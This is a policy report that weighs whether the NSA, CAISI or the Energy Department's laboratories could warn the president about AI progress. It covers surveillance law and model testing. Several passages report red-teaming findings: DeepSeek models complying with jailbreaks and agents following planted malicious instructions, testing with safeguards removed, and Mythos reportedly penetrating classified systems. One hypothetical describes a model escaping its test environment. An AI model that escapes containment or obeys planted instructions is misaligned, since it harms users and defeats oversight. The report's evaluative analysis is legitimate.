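Suppose a Chinese company is training a powerful model with state help and does not intend to publish it. Messages between the company and a ministry might reveal the budget, the deadline and what officials want the model for. Chip purchases could leave more records, because brokers, shippers and banks outside China must write to each other about them. An engineer might send a colleague the model's test scores months before anyone in Washington could get them another way.

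Intercepts could be most valuable after someone steals an American model. If the NSA catches the hackers discussing the theft, or sees an enormous file arrive on a server it is already watching, it can identify the thief and warn the president that a foreign government now has the model's abilities.

Interception works less well on people who work in the same building, because they can discuss results in person and keep them on an internal network. When people use end-to-end encryption, the company carrying their messages cannot hand over readable text, although it may still have records of who contacted whom. The people the NSA overhears can also be wrong. For example, ministry officials may believe a manager who exaggerates a model's scores to please them. An analyst who reads that "the new run worked" also needs to know what the run was for, and a linguist or a specialist in Chinese politics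 probably would not know.

Interception also adds little when the evidence is public. The signs of DeepSeek's progress were in papers and patents, which the NSA has no special advantage in reading. So intercepts are a good source on intentions, purchases and theft, but a much weaker one on how capable a model is. Learning that usually requires testing the model.

### Section 702 and its lapse

One of the NSA's main ways of reading foreign messages is in legal trouble. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, passed in 2008, allowed the government to direct American email, phone and cloud companies to hand over the messages of foreigners abroad without a separate court order for each person. First, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence wrote procedures for choosing targets and handling what the agencies collected, and a special court reviewed the procedures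 and could approve them for up to a year. The Director's office estimates that there were 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

The law lapsed on 12 June 2026, after both chambers of Congress rejected a short renewal. Al-Monitor's *Trump names US attorney Jay Clayton new intelligence chief* reported that some members did not want Bill Pulte, then the acting Director, overseeing the power. The law was already disputed because Americans who write to a foreign target have their messages collected too, and the FBI and other agencies can search those messages without a warrant. The FBI made 7,413 such searches in 2025, down from 119,383 in 2022.

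Collection has continued anyway. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal* (2026) explains that existing authorisations last until their own expiry dates, and the surveillance court reportedly approved a full year in March 2026. The Brennan Center for Justice, an advocacy group, calculates that this approval expires on 17 March 2027. Senator Chuck Grassley warned before the lapse that companies might go to court and that some collection could stop, according to News From The States. But the companies' position looks weak, because the surveillance court can still order them to comply, and in 2008 it ruled that orders issued under an earlier law remained in force after that law expired.

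The larger effect on AI would come after March. The government would then generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A scientist at a Chinese military laboratory would probably qualify, but a researcher at a private Chinese lab or a broker in Malaysia who sells smuggled chips to anyone who pays might not.

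The loss would be uneven, because Section 702 covers only data that American companies hold. Engineers in Beijing who use Chinese apps were mostly outside it already, and the NSA can still intercept their messages abroad under other authority. Brokers, suppliers and foreign partners who use American email or cloud services would be harder to follow. The government says more than 60 percent of the president's daily briefing relies on Section 702 (Michigan Public, 2026), but it does not appear to have said how much of that concerns AI.

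In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director asked Congress to restore the law. Supporters want to attach it to the annual defence bill, but on 18 November it was still undecided whether the bill would include it. Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, reports that the senior Democrats on both intelligence committees want to renew the law before the new Congress arrives. Senator Ron Wyden opposes doing so without major reforms and wants a warrant requirement. This requirement would do little harm to intelligence on Chinese AI, since it would apply to searches for Americans' messages, but failing to renew the law would do more.

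### Testing American models

In early August, the administration reportedly finished the early-access framework required by Executive Order 14409. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) reports that in October it was still unclear which models the unpublished text covered. The NSA does not appear to have disclosed a threshold, the name of any designated model, or the number of people doing the testing.

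In late August, Tim Kosiba, the NSA's deputy director, gave one of the few public accounts of the agency's dealings with developers. "We want access to all the models," he told a conference, according to Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026). He would not say which companies were talking to the agency or whether any had shown it an unreleased model. The White House had told developers that month that the program would exclude open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The NSA could presumably download and test those without the developers' help.

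The agency does have experience with at least one very capable model. According to a New York Times report cited by Defense One, the NSA was experimentally using versions of Anthropic's Mythos to test the defences of American military networks, and evaluating how well Mythos could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian ones. Defense One (2026) also reported that in June Senator Mark Warner relayed a remark by Rudd that Mythos had needed only hours to get into nearly all of "our classified systems". This is a senator's account of a conversation, and it leaves out how the test worked. If it is roughly right, the NSA had learned something about AI that the president urgently needed to know.

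That same month, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because the Commerce Department had imposed export controls on Anthropic. The administration later lifted them, but another department's decision had interrupted the work of the agency that is supposed to judge these models.

The NSA's most recent warning came on 2 December 2026, after American AI companies told the government about discoveries that weaken some cryptography now in use. In a joint statement, the NSA, CISA and the National Cyber Director said there was no "immediate and widespread threat", but that industry and government needed to upgrade their systems quickly. The NSA also told operators of the country's most sensitive systems to "immediately accelerate" their move to stronger encryption, according to Raw Story's *NSA 'red alert' sets off mass freakout over 'nuclear secrets' threat* (2026).

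This was a real warning about an AI advance. The agency assessed a technical development and told people who could act what to do about it. But the companies had made the discoveries and chosen to report them, and the subject was cryptography, which the NSA has studied since it began. It is much less clear who at the NSA could assess a company's report that its model could now do most of the company's research.

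### Can hacking ability stand in for general progress?

There is a good argument that it can. To break into a well-defended network, a model has to read unfamiliar code, plan many steps ahead and recover from failures, and other long technical tasks require much the same skills. The result is also hard to fake, because the model either gets in or doesn't. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Anthropic did not set out to make Mythos a hacking tool, which suggests that the ability came with broader improvement. The December statement likewise links the threat to cryptography with the models' success on unsolved problems in mathematics.

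But companies can change a hacking score without changing much else. A developer could raise a model's score sharply with extra training on security work, or lower it by removing hacking material from the training data. Another problem, raised in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), is that important abilities increasingly come from many models working together. Testing one model at a time could miss what a thousand copies can do together.

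The designation has a more basic flaw as an indicator, which is that it is only a yes or no. By August several developers had released models with abilities similar to Mythos's, and if every new leading model crosses the threshold, analysts learn nothing new from the label. A running record of scores, with the time and money each model needed, would be far more useful, because an analyst could see whether progress was speeding up and ask why. The NSA may well keep such a record already.

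### Secrecy and trust

Critics of the new testing system object first to its secrecy. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, complained that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot see or contest the test that earns the model the label. De Mooy points out that the government has long published export-control thresholds, such as the length of encryption keys, while keeping its assessment methods classified. The NSA could do something similar for AI.

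A secret test is useful for warning because companies cannot train their models to pass it. The president can still read a classified warning, but too few experts can check the result, which is a more serious problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside the agency to catch mistakes. It proposes that the Pentagon use federally funded research centers, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, as independent assessors. Their staff already work with secret material and do not depend on AI companies for money, so the government could get a second opinion without publishing anything.

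Trust between the NSA and technology companies is a harder problem. In 2013 Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, disclosed how much the agency was collecting from American technology companies, and Section 702 was the legal basis for many of the programs he revealed. The NSA now wants some of the same companies as voluntary partners. Google, for example, can be legally required to give the NSA a customer's messages, and the agency would also like early access to Google's next model. Google's customers in Germany or India may not be reassured that the second kind of cooperation is voluntary.

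The NSA can reply that testing a model does not require reading anyone's conversations, and that over 1,000 cybersecurity companies joined its Collaboration Center after Snowden. Walter argued that foreign hackers target these firms whether or not they work with the agency. These are fair points that probably persuade companies to share information about attacks, but sharing an unreleased model is riskier for them. A covered model is a "strong candidate" for export controls, according to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication. Commerce restricted Anthropic's models ten days after Trump signed an order that disclaimed any licensing requirement. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is now voluntary in name only. A developer that expects the NSA's label to lead to a ban has a reason to show the agency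 its model as late as possible.

### A military agency that hacks

The NSA belongs to the Defense Department, and Rudd also leads US Cyber Command, which carries out the military's cyber operations. He told senators in January that his first priority is speed. An analyst there will probably find it easier to get attention for a Chinese system that threatens American forces than for an American system that its own developer struggles to control. The Pentagon is also fighting Anthropic in court over limits the company set on military uses of its models. The NSA has kept working with Anthropic through special arrangements, but the company may still be careful about what it tells any part of the department.

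Because of the NSA's military ties, commanders pay attention to it, and its director can get a meeting with almost anyone in Washington. But the director has no duty to tell the White House about an advance that matters mainly outside defence and hacking.

The NSA also breaks into foreign networks, so it has an interest in the tools it is judging. If it found that a new model was very good at hacking, it might want to use the model secretly before anyone else learned of its abilities. It could also designate models too readily to get early access to them, or play down the dangers of a model its own operators relied on. There is no public evidence that it has done any of these things, but the general who would weigh a warning against a secret advantage also benefits from that advantage.

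The best reply is that skilled attackers make the best judges of hacking ability. Few other testers can compare a model with the government's own hackers or try it against secret networks, and a ban on using the models would leave the NSA's testers knowing less. Walter also insisted in 2024 that the Collaboration Center's work with companies has no role in offensive operations. The new structure may help a little, since Rudd is expected to put the agency's elite hackers in the global intelligence center and its defenders in the cybersecurity center. But both would still report to him, so outside assessors would be a stronger safeguard.

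### The center and the NSA on the three tests

| Test | AI Security Center | The NSA as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | Fair. It knows how people attack AI systems but has no public record of forecasting AI progress. | Strong on hacking and cryptography, unproven on AI in general. |
| Access to AI companies | Fair. Its partnerships are voluntary and mostly concern foreign threats. | Fair. It uses leading models and can ask for early access, but companies can refuse and other departments can interrupt it. |
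| Links to policymakers | Weak. It has no known route of its own to the White House. | Fair. Its intelligence reaches the president, but its director answers to the Pentagon and has no duty to warn about general progress. |

The center is therefore a poor choice as sole producer of AI warnings, and it has no authority to coordinate the work of ODNI or Commerce. The wider NSA would be an excellent source of information for whichever agency does the job. Its intercepts could show what foreign labs are buying, planning and stealing, and its tests could track AI models' hacking ability more closely than any public benchmark.

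It would be more useful still if it saw models earlier. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by former Trump officials, calls undisclosed internal models a loophole in the June order and wants companies to disclose their most capable models at any stage of development. If the president adopted that rule, he could also tell the NSA director to send every model's scores to the official responsible for AI warning, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

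## Could the Center for AI Standards and Innovation do it?

The NSA's tests focus on hacking, so they could miss an advance in another field. CAISI, a small office in the Commerce Department, tests for a wider range of abilities. Its staff examine American models before release, test Chinese ones and estimate how many months separate the two. This work is closer to measuring AI progress than anything ODNI or the NSA is known to publish. But CAISI has had no permanent director since the summer, and the White House made its biggest decisions about AI models this year without relying much on CAISI's work.

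### From safety institute to CAISI

The Biden administration created the office as the AI Safety Institute after the president's October 2023 executive order on AI. It put the institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. In early 2025 the institute looked unlikely to survive the change of president. In February, Vice President JD Vance told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety". About a week later, Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025) reported that the Trump administration was targeting the institute in its mass firings of probationary employees.

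In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick kept the office but renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that people had used national security as a pretext for "censorship and regulations". FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* pointed out at the time that the office's work had hardly changed.

NIST lists CAISI's current mandate on its *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, which uses the office's newest name. One line, which comes close to a duty to warn, requires CAISI to "Lead evaluations and assessments of capabilities of U.S. and adversary SI systems" and to assess "the state of international SI competition". It doesn't require predictions or specify who should receive the results. When CAISI tests for security risks, it must focus on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and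 biological and chemical weapons. That rule is sensible for testing, but it would be awkward for an office that issues warnings, because they often concern something that nobody can demonstrate yet.

CAISI has very little money for this work. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts CAISI's funding at about $15 million by adding half of a two-year loan from a federal technology fund. ODNI says it saves roughly twice that each year by running a smaller counterproliferation center. CAISI's staff is small, but Transformer reports that people in Washington rate its technical talent among the strongest in the city. Its head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, used to lead OpenAI's work on alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what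 people intend.

The center's staff have other work. NIST lists guidance on monitoring AI systems after release, a project on standards for AI agents, and help for the agency that buys AI tools for the rest of the government. A new duty to warn would compete with all of these for staff time.

Leadership has been the most visible problem. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he became director. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after about three months. The Next Web's *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* reported that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would fill in and that Commerce expected to name a permanent director within weeks. Raman had led NIST for only a few weeks at that point. In November the center still had no permanent director, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an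 Associated Press report published by ABC News.

### What the companies let it test

OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements in 2024 that gave the institute access to major new models before and after their public release, MeriTalk reported. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed similar agreements in May 2026. CAISI also renegotiated the two older agreements to fit Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

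The developer often supplies a version with reduced or removed safeguards, because if an ordinary version refuses to attack a computer network, the testers can't tell whether it lacks the ability or its safeguards stopped it. One layer of safeguards consists of separate filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. The other is training, after which the model itself tends to refuse dangerous requests. When CAISI measured three American models for a study in July 2026, it had the filters turned off but left the trained refusals in place. Its scores may therefore slightly understate what a thief could get from a stolen model, since a thief could remove both layers.

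Evaluators from other agencies may take part, and the agreements allow testing on classified systems. CAISI can also retest a model after release, which would show whether users had found ways to make it do more than its developer expected.

A company can refuse almost any of this, because no law requires it to cooperate. NIST's announcement mentions no minimum notice before a release, no list of models that a company must submit and no penalty for holding one back. The tests measure what a model can do, so they might not show how much it was speeding up the developer's research. The May announcement also did not include Meta, which later signed the White House accord.

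Companies have a particular reason to be cautious with CAISI, because its parent department imposed the export controls on Anthropic's models. A lab that shows CAISI an alarming result is showing it to the department that could ban the model. CAISI cannot ban models itself, but that may not reassure a company's lawyers.

### The TRAINS task force

CAISI doesn't have to know everything about weapons and hacking, because it can borrow experts. In November 2024 the institute formed the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) task force, which it chairs. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* names the founding members:

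- the Defense Department, including its chief AI office and the NSA
- the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories
- the Department of Homeland Security, including CISA
- the National Institutes of Health

By May 2026 more than ten agencies were taking part. Members work together to develop tests, attack models to find weaknesses, and assess risks. Their subjects include nuclear and biological weapons, cyberattacks, critical infrastructure and conventional military power.

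TRAINS is the closest thing the government has to a network for interpreting signs of dangerous AI. If a model gave surprisingly good advice on growing a virus, CAISI could ask a government biologist whether the advice would work. But the task force covers particular dangers rather than general AI progress, and ODNI was not a founding member. The NSA could contribute foreign intelligence, but the task force's public description doesn't require anyone to combine that intelligence with the test results and take a joint judgement to the president.

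### Measuring China's models

The best public evidence of CAISI's skill is its testing of Chinese models. All the models covered here are open-weight, so CAISI can test them without permission.

| Published | Model | How far behind the best American models |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | Behind on almost every test, most of all in software and hacking |
| December 2025 | Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking | Only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
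| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About eight months |
| July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About six months overall and four in hacking, judging by the release dates of the American models it matched |

The first study compared the three DeepSeek models with four American ones: OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4. It used 19 benchmarks, some public and some built by CAISI with universities and other agencies. In software engineering and hacking, the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* also reported that one American model cost 35 percent less to use for similar performance.

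The models differed more on security. When the testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. AI agents using that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents using the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by an attacker. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did.

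Eric Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the study "a political hit piece disguised as science" and objected that there was no evidence of backdoors, spyware or data theft. The announcement was certainly political, with Lutnick declaring that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". But the main findings, on how easily people can trick the models, could be right even if DeepSeek had hidden nothing in them. A more serious weakness, for warning, is that NIST's summary did not estimate how long DeepSeek would take to catch up, so an official who read that it was "trailing far behind" could not tell whether that meant three months or three years.

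The 2026 studies are more useful. To evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) adapted item response theory, a method for marking exams, by treating each AI model as a student and each task as a question. A model with ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty are equal. CAISI then found the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the recorded successes and failures. On the resulting scale, a model that scores 400 points higher has ten times the odds of solving a given task.

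OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. If DeepSeek's model had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would therefore solve it about 93 percent of the time. Among American models, DeepSeek's most resembled GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures suggested a lag of only two months. Private tests explain much of the difference. On SWE-bench Verified, a public set of software problems, DeepSeek's model scored 74 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 81. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps secret, DeepSeek's model scored 44 and GPT-5.5 scored 78. A developer can prepare a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so an agency without its own tests would have believed that China had nearly caught up.

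CAISI also took care to be fair to the Chinese models. It chose its tests before seeing the results, and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running the model properly. For GLM-5.2, it used the instructions that Z.ai recommended for mathematics problems, because scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without them. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) also included results in the model's favour, including that none of the publicly known attacks hijacked it.

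The evidence that China's lag shrank from eight months to six between May and July is thin. The two studies used slightly different tests. The second left out an abstract reasoning test on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done badly, and added one on exploiting software flaws. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored no better than DeepSeek's model. An average lag also obscures differences between abilities. The Chinese models were almost level with the American ones in mathematics but far behind in programming. A president would need to know the lag in the particular ability that mattered, as CAISI provided for hacking.

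### What released models can tell us about unreleased ones

The eight-month figure is based on publicly released models, so the gap between companies' internal models could be larger or smaller. Suppose the best American internal model is four months ahead of the best public American one, and the best Chinese internal model is two months ahead of the best public Chinese one. The gap between internal models would then be ten months. If the Chinese internal model were instead six months ahead of the public one, the gap would be six months.

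CAISI can partly correct for this with American models, because developers show it some unreleased ones, but for Chinese models it has only what companies publish. It downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models and ran them on its own servers. If a Chinese company offered a model only as an online service, CAISI would have to send the company its secret test questions to test it. If a military laboratory kept a model to itself, CAISI would have nothing to test. It has no spies or intercepts, so it would depend on the NSA or the CIA even to learn that the model existed.

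The lag still works as a crude forecast. If Chinese models reach American levels of hacking ability about four months later, Washington gets about four months' notice of a dangerous Chinese model once an American one appears. Anthropic revealed Claude Mythos Preview, with its leap in hacking ability, in April 2026, so a reader of CAISI's July assessment might have expected a Chinese counterpart around August. On 14 August Z.ai announced that it would delay the public download of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Chinese open models were closing in on the American frontier.

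One rough success doesn't prove that the method works, and CAISI had not published a forecast, but its staff had the numbers to make one. With a duty to warn, they could have told the White House in July to expect such a model within weeks, and operators of power grids and hospitals could have started repairing their systems before Z.ai's announcement. Forecasters couldn't use the lag to predict a Chinese lab overtaking the American ones, though, because there would be no earlier American model to compare the Chinese model with.

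### Has the government classified its results?

The administration has stopped CAISI from publishing most of its results, though there is no public evidence of a general order to classify them. On 9 June 2026 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration carried out Executive Order 14409. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarised the report, says National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. Some of its results are probably secret, since its agreements allow classified testing.

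CAISI (2026) still released its GLM-5.2 assessment during the pause, on 17 July, more than five weeks after the report in the Journal. Perhaps the restriction applied only to American models, or officials made an exception for a study showing China behind. The Associated Press says Congress began asking in August why the reports had stopped. In November, it described CAISI as no longer publishing its research.

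As with the NSA's tests, secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch. Anyone with enough computing power could repeat CAISI's public tests on GLM-5.2 and complain if the scores came out differently. Senator Ted Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser that open findings help outside researchers, and asked both officials to let CAISI publish as much as possible while it worked with the NSA. Officials can also more easily ignore a private report than one that Congress and the newspapers have read.

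### A testing office in a department for business

CAISI's director reports to the head of NIST, who reports to the Commerce Secretary, who sees the president. A warning would have to pass through two people with many other concerns. According to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026), when Amazon was worried about the safety of Anthropic's models in 2026, its government contact was Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who does not directly oversee AI testing. Amazon evidently went to him because he has influence.

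Transformer describes the same problem. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's newest model days before the export controls took it offline, and Fall was briefed on what the model could do. But the decision came out of a contest among White House officials, cabinet members and business leaders, and CAISI's findings apparently counted for little, even though it had technical depth and access to the model.

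More recently, officials have asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office, two former government officials told the Associated Press. Some people think this could bring the center more prominence and money. Critics fear that the White House will soften findings that embarrass the technology industry. Both could happen. A warning office needs a direct line to the White House, but an informal one depends on personal relationships and leaves no public record of what the staff reported.

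CAISI's own duties also conflict. It must guard American companies against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and help NIST secure American dominance of international standards. If it found that an American model could help an amateur make a nerve agent, European regulators would want to restrict the model and would cite the finding. CAISI would then be responsible for opposing at least some of the restrictions its own finding had prompted. A good director could manage this, but would have to do so inside a department whose main purpose is to help American business grow.

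The best argument for leaving CAISI in Commerce is that companies trust it more than they would trust a spy agency. CAISI cannot fine them, read their customers' messages or use their models to attack foreign networks. In early June, OpenAI publicly called for the administration to strengthen it. If CAISI moved to a more powerful agency, officials might take its warnings more seriously, but companies might give it fewer models to test.

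### The British comparison

The UK AI Security Institute does similar work with almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to Transformer. (The Associated Press puts CAISI's budget at one-eighth of the British institute's, but leaves out the loan.) OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's report on Mythos and Fable both list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from CAISI. CAISI may have found some that the companies didn't mention, but the difference is still striking, since both companies are American.

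The British institute has no direct power to regulate companies either, so legal authority can't explain its advantage. Its staff have closer ties to the rest of the government. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In September 2025 it appointed an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's counterpart to the NSA. It also works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which can act on the institute's findings about hacking.

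The American and British institutes agreed in 2024 to test models together, so the US government can presumably learn a good deal from the British government. But the president could not hold a British office accountable for failing to warn the US.

### What H.R. 9363 would change

U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), a bill before the House, would give CAISI a basis in law and a job much closer to warning. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who also co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, introduced it as H.R. 9363 on 18 June 2026 with co-sponsors from both parties. The bill would keep the office in NIST but rename it again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

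The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would have the center assess trends in American and adversaries' AI and compare both against "key artificial intelligence capabilities milestones". Because the director would choose these milestones, they would effectively be indicators. Each year the Commerce Secretary would have to report to two congressional committees on new abilities that matter for national security, including ones that AI systems could "plausibly possess in the upcoming years". At its markup, the committee added the task of evaluating trends in autonomous AI research and development, which fills another gap.

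The bill would also improve CAISI's standing. The White House would have to include CAISI's director in any discussion among agencies about AI policy. The director could send assessments to the National Security Council and the president's science office without going through Commerce. But the bill wouldn't require the director to send anything or the Council to reply, and a yearly report to Congress would be too slow.

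Testing would stay voluntary, and the center would get no power to make or enforce rules. Companies would also get a promise that no government could use what they share with the center to regulate their related activities. This should make them more willing to share information, but it could also limit what officials can do after a warning, depending on how courts interpret "regulate". If a developer told the center that its new model had escaped from a test environment, officials could repair government networks or ask the company to stop. If they banned the model because of that report, the company might sue.

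The bill authorises a modest $20 million a year and lets the center hire up to 15 technical experts at salaries as high as the vice president's. Obernolte himself called the amount "insufficient". He proposed $100 million and no limit on experts, then withdrew both amendments. According to Transformer, a House rule kept the committee from going above $20 million. The center would close after five years unless Congress renewed it.

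The committee approved the bill 29–0 on 25 June, but it still needed to pass the full House and the Senate. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse on 3 January unless Congress passes it first. If it lapses, sponsors would have to reintroduce it, and could ask for more money. It may have a reasonable chance in the new Congress, since nobody on the committee voted against it. Democrats will take the majority in January, and *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards* (Dille, 2026) reports that the industry group Chamber of Progress is already asking the new Congress to act.

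### CAISI on the three tests

| Test | CAISI in December 2026 | If H.R. 9363 became law |
|---|---|---|
| Technical depth | Strong but thinly spread. It builds its own tests in several fields and can dispute a developer's scores. | Stronger, with better-paid experts and a duty to follow automated AI research |
| Access to AI companies | Fair. At least five developers have agreed to share unreleased models, but any of them can stop. | Still fair. Companies would have less reason to hold back but no duty to share. |
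| Links to policymakers | Weak. It sits low in Commerce under an acting director, and its new link to the White House is informal. | Fair, with a seat in policy discussions and a direct route to the National Security Council |

CAISI could produce useful warnings about released models and some American models still in development. It could not be the only producer of AI warnings, because it would not know about a secret Chinese project unless an intelligence agency told it. It would also make a poor lead coordinator for now. Its experience chairing TRAINS would help, but a NIST office has no authority to tell the CIA what to collect, and this year CAISI could not get its own department to give its findings much weight.

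## Could the Energy Department's laboratories do it?

The Energy Department's 17 national laboratories have much of what CAISI lacks, and ten of them helped found TRAINS, the task force that CAISI chairs. According to a 2024 U.S. Senate bill, the laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers. Many of these staff have high security clearances, and some have spent their careers working out what foreign weapons scientists are doing. But nobody appears to have asked the laboratories to judge how fast AI in general is improving, and their department is now one of the government's keenest promoters of AI.

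### Who owns the laboratories and who pays

The government owns the laboratories' sites, and contractors employ most of the staff. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2025) lists its operator as Lawrence Livermore National Security, LLC, a company that a federal field office oversees. Five laboratories matter most for AI warning.

| Laboratory | Main work | What it could add |
|---|---|---|
| Livermore, California | Nuclear weapons design | Intelligence analysts who study foreign technology; one of the world's fastest supercomputers |
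| Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nuclear weapons design | OpenAI's models on a classified supercomputer; biologists who can check a model's advice |
| Sandia, New Mexico and California | Engineering the non-nuclear parts of weapons | Specialists in chips and electronics |
| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Energy, materials and computing research | Experience of building very large computers; experts on enriching uranium |
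| Argonne, Illinois | Basic science and energy research | Experience of building very large computers |

Livermore, Los Alamos and Sandia belong to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the country's nuclear weapons and is a semi-autonomous agency within the department. Oak Ridge and Argonne belong to the department's Office of Science.

Sponsors pay for most of the laboratories' work. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory received $2.3 billion in fiscal 2019, according to its *Science and Technology on a Mission* (2019). Of that, 61 percent was for weapons work, 12 percent came from the Defense Department, and 6 percent was for nonproliferation and counterterrorism combined. The shares have probably changed since, but a laboratory still mostly studies what sponsors pay it to study. It could employ hundreds of people able to follow AI progress and still not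 follow it, because no sponsor had asked it to.

### How a laboratory's analysis reaches Washington

After the first Soviet atomic test, American intelligence agencies needed people who understood nuclear weapons. In 1965 the CIA and the Atomic Energy Commission, the Energy Department's forerunner, signed an agreement for Z Division, a group at Livermore, to assess foreign nuclear programs, according to a history by Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. An analyst there might have a photograph of a building, an air sample and an order for special steel. Colleagues who had designed weapons could tell the analyst what the buyer might make with that steel and what else the buyer would need.

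The group's successor, Z Program, covers much more than nuclear weapons. In 2025 Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory advertised for a senior analyst in the program to study "critical, emerging, and disruptive technologies", potentially including AI, advanced computing and microelectronics. The analyst would combine information from all sources into finished assessments that meet the intelligence community's standards. This is close to the work of an AI warning analyst, although the advertisement does not fix the subjects, which the sponsors help to choose.

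Laboratory staff have also thought about warning. *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018), a Livermore book about technologies that could upset the balance of power, has a section on analysing foreign science "for Strategic Warning". According to the Atlantic Council, a later volume came out of a collaboration between Livermore, Los Alamos and the NIC.

Z Program is linked to the rest of the government through the Energy Department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence, which has been part of the intelligence community by law since 1992. The Department of Energy's *About the Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (IN)* describes 14 intelligence units at laboratories, plants and other sites, and 15 counterintelligence field offices. The office already follows "strategic scientific and technological developments and trends", so it could cover foreign AI without a new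 law. It can send the laboratories' work to other agencies, and those agencies can sponsor work at a laboratory under the office's supervision. For instance, the CIA could pay Livermore to estimate the computing power of a Chinese data center, and the CIA would receive the answer.

The Energy Secretary appoints the director of the department's Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence, and the director reports to the Secretary, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Department of Energy’s Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence (OICI)* (2024). The office also runs a 24-hour operations center with top-secret communications to the White House. An urgent message could reach the White House in minutes, but someone would still have to persuade a busy official to act on it.

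The 2002 estimate on Iraq is a discouraging precedent. The State Department's correct footnote about the aluminium tubes relied on Energy Department experts, who knew more about enrichment centrifuges than anyone else in the government. But the Energy Department still joined the majority in concluding, on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. Its specialists were right about the tubes, but this did not change the conclusion that reached the president.

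### Testing commercial models for nuclear secrets

The department's best-documented AI testing covers nuclear weapons. A private company cannot easily check whether its model reveals weapons secrets, because its staff are not allowed to know them. In April 2024, NNSA specialists began testing, in a top-secret setting, whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal dangerous nuclear information. They later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in a pilot that was due to run until February 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic did not disclose the findings.

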